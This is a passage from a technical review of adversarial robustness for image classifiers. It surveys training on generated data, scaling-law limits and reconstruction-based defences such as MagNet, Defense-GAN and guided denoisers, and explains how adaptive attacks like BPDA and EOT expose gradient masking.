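But the extra images have to be relevant. In the Gaussian problem, if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to the two classes, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.83 points. But images further down the ranking of Tiny Images are less likely to show any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

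### Generated images

An image generator can supply as many relevant images as needed. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generators on only the original training images and used the generated images to reach a robust accuracy of 66.1% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100. This beat most earlier results that relied on extra real photographs.

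It is odd that this works, since the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier also has. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes that generated images fill the space between the training images more densely and with more variety than cropping or blending can, so the classifier has to be stable in many more places. That would fit another finding by Gowal and colleagues, that even unrealistic images drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution can improve robustness. *Fixing Data Augmentation* also partly revises Rice and colleagues' finding on ordinary augmentation, by showing that it does help when the model's weights are averaged during training.

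Wang, Pang and colleagues then tested whether a better generator gives a more robust classifier. Earlier work had used DDPM, an early diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step). They replaced it with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and left the rest of the training almost unchanged. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. EDM's FID was 1.97 and DDPM's was 3.17, although people can't see the difference.

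They generated 5 million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest for their intended class. Each training batch was 30% original images and 70% generated ones. A 28-layer network trained this way reached a robust accuracy of 63.35%, almost the same as the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with 100 million DDPM images. With 50 million EDM images, the 28-layer network reached 67.2% and WRN-70-16 reached 70.7%. Robust overfitting also disappeared.

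Generated images also improve robustness on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, they raised robust accuracy from about 30%, the best result without them, to 42.7%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures in 200 classes, robust accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.4% when the generator had trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.3% when it had trained on all of ImageNet. More real photographs therefore still help, even when only the generator trains on them.

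Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a training signal that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

### Where scaling leads

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.5, and the networks saw almost every image only once. To the results of these runs they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

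L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on the FID, so worse images make extra data less useful and leave a higher final loss. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two image sets that were not used to fit it.

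When the images are good, the formula implies that network size and data should increase at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the WRN-70-16 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights, on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.6%, nearly a percentage point higher. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%.

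Robust accuracy is predicted to level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind the study's best network, too far for any fitted curve to be reliable. A second, more flexible formula gave a similar final loss, which makes the plateau somewhat more believable than the exact amount of computation. Both estimates assume today's training methods and architectures.

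### Images that also fool people

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from some attacked images no longer matching their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and the language model GPT-4 label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The three people then labelled the originals.

The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. If they were also right on every image the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.3%.

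The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that at most one of the four testers gave the right label and none did so with high confidence. In 39% of these, most testers made the same mistake as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

Perturbations within the usual budget of 8/255 therefore sometimes change an image's true label, which they are not supposed to do. It is less certain how often this happens, because all three people who labelled the images belonged to the research team. By the study's figures, they also mislabelled more than a tenth of these images before any attack, so some of the 10% shortfall comes from images that were already hard to label.

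Robust networks still classify some images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two robust ImageNet classifiers from a set of four. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, and each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. Every answer agreed with exactly one classifier in the pair, so the average had to be 50%, and the result shows only that none of the four was better than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

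### Larger networks and better recipes on ImageNet

Progress on ImageNet has come from elsewhere. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison, 29 used no extra training data. What changed was the networks and the way researchers trained them. Reznik and colleagues give figures for their four classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255:

| Network | Type | Weights | Robust accuracy |
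| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 62.3% |

These AutoAttack results come from only 1,000 images, so each could be off by about 3 points. ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule. The other three models trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation, so the differences among them probably come from size and design. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are about the same size and perform about equally well, although ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network and Swin-L is a transformer.

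Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) instead changed the first layers of networks such as ConvNeXt, which cut the image into separate patches. They replaced this step with a convolutional stem, which is several layers that scan overlapping regions. One of their ConvNeXt networks has the highest standard accuracy, 81.5%, of the robust ImageNet models that Bunzel lists.

### MeanSparse and the current leaders

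In July 2026, the same method led all four RobustBench rankings that Bunzel examined:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 62.12% |

The newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may not be the best results achieved so far.

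*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network that has already been adversarially trained. For each channel in the network, it records the mean and spread of the values on ordinary training images. It then adds a step that replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself and leaves other values unchanged. For example, if a channel's mean is 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.2, a value of 2.1 becomes 2.0, while 3.5 stays the same. Small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can use many of them together. Removing them barely lowers standard accuracy.

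MeanSparse improves robust accuracy modestly. On CIFAR-10, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the same architecture reaches 75.28% with MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, the figure rises from the 42.67% of Wang, Pang and colleagues to 44.78%. Part of the gain may come from gradient masking, because the added step has zero gradient wherever its output is constant. *MeanSparse* acknowledges this problem but tests an adaptive attack only on a small network, ResNet-18. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, which limits how much masking can inflate the score, but a gain of about 2 points could still shrink under an attack designed for the method.

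### Adapting pretrained networks

All of these CIFAR networks were trained from scratch, which took a lot of compute. It takes less to start with a network already trained on ordinary images and make it robust by training only a small number of weights. This is usually done with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to it. A variant called AdvLoRA applies this to models that link images with text. But the resulting network is usually less robust than one in which all the weights can change.

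To find the weights that matter most, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained ViT-B, a transformer with 85 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and added up the size of each weight's gradient. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in the trained network cut its robust accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut standard accuracy from 85% to 30%, so these weights matter for more than robustness.

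Their method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then trains only those and keeps the rest at their pretrained values. These weights come only from the main attention and feed-forward matrices, so 5% of the weights in those matrices is 3.6% of all the weights in ViT-B. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
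| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 41.2% | 38.6% | 41.6% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 35.9% | 29.9% | 33.2% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 22.6% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 14.9% | 4.9% | 14.3% |

SAFT beats LoRA every time and usually falls slightly short of full training. When Wang, Ding and Wang selected 5% of the weights by their gradients on ordinary images instead of attacked ones, robust accuracy under PGD was 25.4%, compared with 44.4% for SAFT. The best selection changes as training proceeds. By the tenth epoch, only about 56% of the chosen weights would still have been selected, and the researchers did not test whether selecting again would help.

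Fine-tuning only 5% of the weights saves some memory but no time. Training still computes every gradient, so it takes as long as full training (about 4.8 hours for ViT-B), and peak memory falls only from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB. This kind of fine-tuning also falls well short of the top leaderboard results. The best CIFAR-10 result here is 41.6%, below the 44% of Mądry's original network and far below the 70% or more that networks trained on tens of millions of generated images have reached.

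## How do encoder-decoder networks clean an attacked image?

A reconstruction defence usually puts an encoder-decoder network in front of the classifier instead of changing the classifier itself, as adversarial training does. The encoder turns the incoming image into an internal code, the decoder builds an image from that code, and the classifier receives only the rebuilt image. The classifier then doesn't need retraining, and one cleaning network may be able to protect several classifiers.

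### The off-manifold argument

Most possible images look like static, so picking the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image at random would practically never produce a digit. Natural images form something like a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) builds a defence on the hypothesis that adversarial examples almost always lie off this surface. A classifier learns only from natural images, so it may generalise badly just off the surface, and it has no way to reject an image that lies far from it.

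A network trained to rebuild natural images should have learned roughly where they lie in the space of all possible images. Given an attacked image, it should return a nearby natural image, which the classifier is more likely to label correctly.

Reconstruction removes only the part of an attacker's change that moves an image off the surface on which natural images lie. Suppose that images have only two pixels, and that in natural images both pixels always have the same value. The encoder takes the average of the two values, and the decoder writes that average into both pixels. This network rebuilds every natural image perfectly. If an attacker changes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the network returns the original (0.5, 0.5). But if the attacker changes both pixels to 0.6, the result is another natural image, and the network returns it unchanged.

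A real network also learns the surface only approximately, and an attacker can exploit its mistakes. Meng and Chen took their results as evidence for the hypothesis, but wrote that they could not rule out that the attacks of the time were too weak.

### Bottlenecks, noise and skip connections

An autoencoder is an encoder-decoder network trained to reproduce its own input. If it has enough capacity, it can learn to copy every pixel, including whatever an attacker has added. A narrow bottleneck prevents this copying. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) used an autoencoder that compressed the 784 pixel values of a digit into 128 numbers and then expanded them back to 784.

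Another way to discourage copying is to corrupt the input. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted image and has to return the original:

L = E ‖ D(x + n) − x ‖²

Here x is the original image, n is the corruption, D is the whole encoder-decoder and E is the average over training images. Copying the input no longer gives a low loss, because the input contains n and the target does not. For a defence, n can be random noise or the changes made by an attack.

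Autoencoders with a bottleneck work better on digits than on photographs. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) put a convolutional denoising autoencoder in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 76.7% to 58.3% because the autoencoder lost too much detail.

They then tried a U-Net, a design from medical imaging. A U-Net has skip connections, which carry the values in each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer of the same resolution, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Their version also predicts only the attacker's change and subtracts it from the input, instead of redrawing the whole image. With the U-Net, accuracy on unmodified images was 75.3%. However, skip connections can also carry part of the attack past the bottleneck.

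Gu and Rigazio showed in 2014 that autoencoders could clean attacked digits. They attacked several MNIST classifiers with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which raised error rates to nearly 100%. They then trained autoencoders to turn the attacked digits back into the originals. The training set also included unmodified digits, so that the autoencoders would learn to leave those unchanged. On new attacked digits, cleaning reduced the error rate to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder had been trained on attacks against a different classifier. A denoising autoencoder trained with only mild random noise did nearly as well, with error rates of 4.9% to 11.5%. Blurring the digits left at least 43% of them misclassified.

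Gu and Rigazio also tested an attacker who treats the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. This attacker could fool the system with changes 41% to 60% smaller than those needed to fool the original classifier. They suggested that the autoencoder had added blind spots of its own because it was trained without reference to classification. They concluded that the whole system must be trained together to be robust, and moved on to a classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to its input. Most later designers of cleaning networks still trained the two parts separately.

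### Rejecting some images and rebuilding the rest

Meng and Chen trained their autoencoders on natural images only, so the defence does not depend on any particular attack. The training loss is the mean squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. For CIFAR-10, where the autoencoder had no real bottleneck, they added random noise to the inputs. At test time, MagNet works in two stages:

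1. Detectors decide whether to reject the image. One kind rejects it if the reconstruction differs too much from the input, ‖x − D(x)‖ > t. The threshold t comes from natural images. For MNIST, each detector may reject at most 0.1% of them. Another kind, used for CIFAR-10, runs the classifier on both x and D(x) and rejects the image if the predicted probabilities differ too much.
2. If no detector objects, an autoencoder called the reformer rebuilds the image, and the classifier labels the result.

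The strongest attack tested was one by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that makes a wrong class outscore the right one by a chosen margin, called the confidence. DeepFool also looks for a small change, by repeatedly stepping towards the nearest decision boundary. The iterative attack is a form of PGD. The table shows accuracy under some of the attacks. In it, ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed.

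| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM (ε = 0.01 / 0.05) | 91.1% | 100% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Iterative, ℓ∞ (ε = 0.01 / 0.025) | 72.0% | 100% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

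MagNet lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. MNIST accuracy stayed above 99% under nine of the ten attacks tested.

The most important caveat to these figures is that the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. Meng and Chen also count an attacked image as correct if MagNet rejects it, so accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images can exceed accuracy on ordinary ones. On MNIST, the FGSM and iterative attacks used ℓ∞ budgets of at most 0.01, a thirtieth of the usual 0.3.

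The detectors and the reformer complement each other. When Meng and Chen raised the confidence of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the changes to the images grew larger and the reformer corrected fewer of them, but the detectors caught more. Accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence levels, where the changes were too large to repair reliably and too small to detect reliably, but it stayed above 80%.

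When the attacker knew the reformer, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Meng and Chen thought it would be very difficult to defend against such an attacker and proposed randomness instead. They trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that favoured different outputs, and picked one at random at test time. With the detectors switched off, an attack computed through one autoencoder left accuracy at about 0% if the defence picked the same one and above 90% if it picked another, for an average of about 81%. The average applies to an attacker who prepares for only one of the eight.

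### Why a small pixel error is not enough

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained their cleaning network on attacked images as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In APE-GAN, the generator is an encoder-decoder whose input is an FGSM image. The generator's loss is 0.7 times the squared pixel error plus 0.3 times a term that is low when the discriminator takes the rebuilt image for an original. At test time, each image passes once through the generator, without the discriminator.

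Cleaning cut the error rate on FGSM images from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST (ε = 0.3), from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.1), and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet (ε = 8/255). The error rate on unmodified images rose by about one percentage point or less. On MNIST, the error rate after cleaning rose to 21.0% when the attack used ε = 0.4 instead of the 0.3 used in training. Shen and colleagues called these attacks white-box, but computed them on the classifier alone.

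On ImageNet, the network did better against an attack it was not trained on. After cleaning, the error rate under the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack was 26.1%, close to the 24.0% for unmodified images. This is probably because the attack, at its lowest confidence setting, stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push it back. Shen and colleagues had to store their attacked images as unrounded numbers, because rounding to the usual 256 levels seriously degraded them. High accuracy against such attacks is therefore weak evidence that a cleaning network works, and attacks that use their whole perturbation budget to push an image far past the boundary are a better test.

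Even a network that removes most of such a change can fail. In the earlier linear example, an attacker who moves all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 in the worst direction shifts the classifier's score by 0.96. If a cleaning network removes three quarters of every pixel's change, the remaining changes of 2/255 are invisible, but they all still point in the worst direction and shift the score by 0.24. If the original image's score was only 0.2 on the correct side of the boundary, the classifier still gets the cleaned image wrong.

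Suppose another network removes the attack completely but adds random errors of 8/255 to every value. Its squared pixel error is sixteen times as large as the first network's. But random errors of that size typically shift the score by only about 0.02, so the classifier gets the image right. The wrong network therefore has the lower loss when the loss measures pixel error.

Liao and colleagues also found that reducing pixel error did not always improve accuracy. For attacks with ε = 4/255, the attacked images had an average pixel error of 0.0177. The U-Net reduced it to 0.0140, while the bottleneck autoencoder increased it to 0.0359. Yet accuracy was 51.4% with the autoencoder and 20.0% with the U-Net. At ε = 16/255, the U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy did not improve.

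To find out why, they compared the classifier's internal values at each layer for the original image and for its attacked version after cleaning. The difference was small at the input but grew from layer to layer, which they called the error amplification effect. At the top layer, it was almost as large as for an attacked image that hadn't been cleaned. The difference caused by random noise did not grow in this way.

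Their remedy was to measure the error inside the classifier:

L = ‖ f(x̂) − f(x) ‖₁

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned version, and f returns the classifier's values at a chosen layer near the top. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute differences. Training changes the U-Net's weights but not the classifier's. In the version they used most, f returns the raw class scores. Another uses the last convolutional layer, and a third replaces the comparison with the ordinary classification loss, which requires labels.

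The training set contained 210,000 attacked images, made from 30,000 ImageNet photographs with one-step and many-step attacks on three classifiers. The table gives accuracy on new images. "Ensemble" stands for ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples computed on several networks.

| Defence | Unmodified | Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v3, 16/255 | Attack on another network, 16/255 |
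| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, class-score loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

Changing the loss raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% at the larger budget. The guided U-Net reached this accuracy even though it left more pixel error than the attack had caused. It tended to subtract too much when removing the attacker's change, and it added changes of its own that made the image easier to classify. Liao and colleagues call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

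The U-Net was trained with Inception v3 but also protected other classifiers. A ResNet with this U-Net in front of it had an accuracy of 71.7% under attack at 16/255, compared with 72.9% when the U-Net was guided by the ResNet itself. A U-Net trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes also worked on the other 250. A version of this design won a contest among 107 teams at the 2017 NIPS conference, in which each defence faced the attacks submitted by all teams.

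However, none of these tests used an attacker who knew about the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call attacks on the classifier alone "white-box", but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be more accurate. The comparison with adversarial training has the same weakness, because those attacks did not target the adversarially trained network either. Later attacks that took the denoiser into account defeated it.

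*Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) also uses the classifier to guide reconstruction. It starts with an autoencoder trained on a large collection of photographs and adjusts the decoder to keep the information the classifier uses. The gradient that reaches the input is then supposed to reflect only the image's general structure, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

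### Restricting what can reach the classifier

A U-Net can output almost any image, including one that still contains an attack. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, allowed only images that a generator could have produced. They trained a GAN on unmodified images, so that its generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. There is no encoder. To clean an image x, the defence searches for the z whose picture comes closest:

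z* = argmin over z of ‖ G(z) − x ‖²

The search starts from ten random choices of z and takes 200 gradient steps from each. The classifier then labels the best match, G(z*), instead of x.

If the search runs for too few steps, the match is poor and the classifier makes mistakes even on unmodified images, but with too many it begins to reproduce some of the attack as well. Samangouei and colleagues found that accuracy on FGSM images fell again after a certain number of steps. They acknowledge that choosing a good number without knowing the attack may be difficult.

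Defense-GAN raised one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 21.7% to 98.8% under FGSM with ε = 0.3, and from 14.1% to 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The classifier's standard accuracy was 99.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format, accuracy under FGSM rose from 10.2% to 87.9%. These were meant to be white-box tests, in which the attacker knew the generator and even the random starting points.

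Their black-box results make this hard to believe. In those tests, the attacker trained a substitute classifier and computed FGSM images on it. These images reduced the accuracy of the same Fashion-MNIST classifier with Defense-GAN to 58.6% or 47.9%, depending on the substitute. An attacker who knows everything should do at least as well as one who has to guess, so the white-box attacks evidently failed to use that knowledge. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the defence's strength to the difficulty of computing gradients through all 200 search steps. That difficulty hinders attacks that need those gradients, but adversarial examples may still exist.

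*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) restricts the code instead of the output. Its first network compresses each 24-bit colour pixel into a code of 12 values, each rounded to 0 or 1, and a second network rebuilds the image from this code. A small change to the image changes the code only if it pushes one of the values across the rounding threshold.

Both networks train together on unmodified CIFAR-10 images:

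L = (1/2N) Σ ‖ Rec(Com(x) + φ) − x ‖² + λ ‖ Com(x) ‖²

Com is the compressing network, Rec is the rebuilding network and N is the number of images. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, with a small weight λ, encourages a code with many zeros. Without the random noise φ, the networks would store information in intermediate values such as 0.4, and rounding would destroy that information. Strong noise during training obscures small differences between values, so the networks learn to use values close to 0 or 1.

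ComDefend lowered a ResNet-50's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92% to 91%. The next table shows its accuracy under attack. BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD.

| Attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 86% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepFool | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| BIM | 78% | 41% | 34% |

BIM does by far the most damage, probably because it takes many steps and keeps changing the image after it has crossed the boundary. On ImageNet, accuracy under BIM at 8/255 was 12%, and standard accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Jia and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on rebuilt images, which raised accuracy under BIM at 8/255 to 47%. They report no attack computed through the compression.

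### Designs from 2025

Recent designs use newer components but mostly still train on pairs of attacked and original images. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) start with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a smaller, smoother copy and three sets of fine detail. They found that attacks mostly corrupt the fine detail. Classifiers also use this detail, so discarding it would hurt accuracy on ordinary images. Their denoiser therefore processes the image and its fine detail separately at three scales, combines them in a transformer, and rebuilds the picture. The training loss is a smoothed version of the absolute pixel error.

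Pramanick and colleagues freeze the trained denoiser and retrain the classifier on attacked images that have passed through it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), retraining raised accuracy under PGD from 74.8% with the denoiser alone to 83.3%. The undefended classifier had a standard accuracy of 92.1%. Retraining helps because the classifier adapts to the small flaws that the denoiser leaves behind. They report no attack computed through the denoiser, so these figures do not measure how the defence performs against an attacker who knows about it.

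Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, treat cleaning as translation from attacked images to ordinary ones. They adapted pix2pix, a GAN for tasks such as turning satellite photographs into maps. The generator is a U-Net with extra residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Its loss combines three terms:

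L = L_GAN + 100 · ‖ x − x̂ ‖₁ + L_features

The first term comes from a discriminator that scores the image patch by patch. The second is the pixel error, and the third measures the difference between the features that VGG19, a standard image classifier, computes for the original and the rebuilt image. The third term resembles the guided denoiser's loss, except that VGG19 is not the classifier being protected.

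For ImageNet, they trained one generator on 18,000 images attacked in six different ways. Their defence takes 2.1 milliseconds to clean an MNIST digit, compared with about 2.5 seconds for Defense-GAN in their tests. Defense-GAN's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was below 10% in those tests, no better than guessing. Their defence reached 94.6% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM.

That last figure is suspicious, because the classifier's accuracy on unmodified images was only 89.6%. Cleaning an attacked image should not make it easier to classify than the original. The generator may benefit from label leaking, as FGSM-trained classifiers do, but Zhang and colleagues do not test for this.

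On ImageNet, the generator lowered the standard accuracy of Inception v3 from 76.8% to 76.1% and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 70.4%. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack against Inception v3 alone and then cleaned the resulting images, so the attack was not optimised against the generator. The 70.4% is therefore not directly comparable to the 62% of the best adversarially trained ImageNet model on RobustBench, because RobustBench runs AutoAttack against the complete defended model.

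## What happens when the attacker knows about the reconstruction network?

A reconstruction network g and a classifier f together form a single classifier, f(g(x)), which maps an image x to a label. Meng and Chen, who designed MagNet, accepted that this combined classifier has adversarial examples of its own unless its labels always agree with people's, and that hiding the defence can only make those examples harder to find.

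In the earlier two-pixel example, the cleaning network replaces both pixel values, a and b, with their average. Suppose the classifier then computes the score 3a − b, and an attacker who wants a higher score may change each value by up to 0.1. Without the cleaning network, the best attack raises a and lowers b, which adds 0.4 to the score. The cleaning network cancels this attack because the average stays the same. But the combined system computes three times the average minus the average, which equals a + b. An attacker who knows this raises both pixels and adds 0.2 to the score. The defence halves the damage, but a test with the original attack would suggest that it removes all of it.

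### Attacking the cleaner and the classifier together

When the evaluator has the cleaning network and can differentiate it, the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole system:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · v

Here v is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the cleaned image g(x). The matrix J(x) holds the rate at which each output pixel of the cleaner changes with each input pixel. Standard deep learning software computes the product of the two automatically, so the evaluator can run ordinary PGD on the two networks as if they were one.

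An evaluator who doesn't have the cleaner's weights can train their own cleaning network the way the defender did, attack it together with the classifier, and submit the resulting images to the real system. This works if the adversarial examples transfer from their copy to the original.

Some cleaners have no useful gradient. For example, if a cleaner rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a value of 0.32 leaves the output at 0.3, so the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this by running the real cleaner to compute the output, but replacing J(x) with the matrix of a similar function that does have a useful gradient. The usual choice is the identity function, because a cleaned image should look much like its input. The gradient is then simply v, the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image. If v is positive for this pixel,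 the attack keeps raising the pixel's value. Under a budget of 8/255, the value can reach 0.351, which the cleaner rounds to 0.4, roughly tripling the attacker's change.

The gradients from BPDA are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker should use the substitute only to calculate gradients. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they found that leaving out the real cleaner altogether made the attack much weaker or useless.

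If the cleaner is random, the gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws r₁ to rₙ at every step:

(1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(f(g(x; rᵢ)), y)

Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, a defence that discards a large random share of the pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD with BPDA reduced accuracy to 35%. Averaging each gradient over 40 random masks reduced it to 15%. The original ME-Net evaluation had instead repeated the whole attack several times, which helps little if every step still follows the gradient from a single mask. Most of the remaining accuracy probably came from the classifier, which had been trained on rebuilt images, since Tramèr and colleagues could not push its accuracy below 10% even without the reconstruction step.

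### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the masking follows directly from the defence's design. It may come from a step with no correct gradient, such as rounding, from randomness, or from a very long calculation in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

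They list five signs that an evaluation suffers from masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

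The published results for Defense-GAN showed two of these signs. Black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones, and the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled even the most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of images, although it could change them by any amount. A defence may have gradient masking without showing any of the signs.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) give a particularly clear example of masking. They compressed and decompressed each ImageNet picture with JPEG 50 times before classifying it, and used a smooth approximation of JPEG to compute gradients. At 8/255, accuracy was 67.9% when PGD used the gradient through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when it used the gradient through one round to attack the same 50-round defence. A defence with a single round of JPEG was 5.5% accurate under attack, so the other 49 rounds had mostly hidden the gradient.

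Gradient masking was common in defences in 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

### The defences of 2017 and 2018

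MagNet's designers had not claimed white-box robustness. They assumed a grey-box attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but not the weights of its autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to this assumption and trained 32 autoencoders of their own. For each image x, they then searched for a changed image x′ that minimised

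‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier loss) + d · (detector loss)

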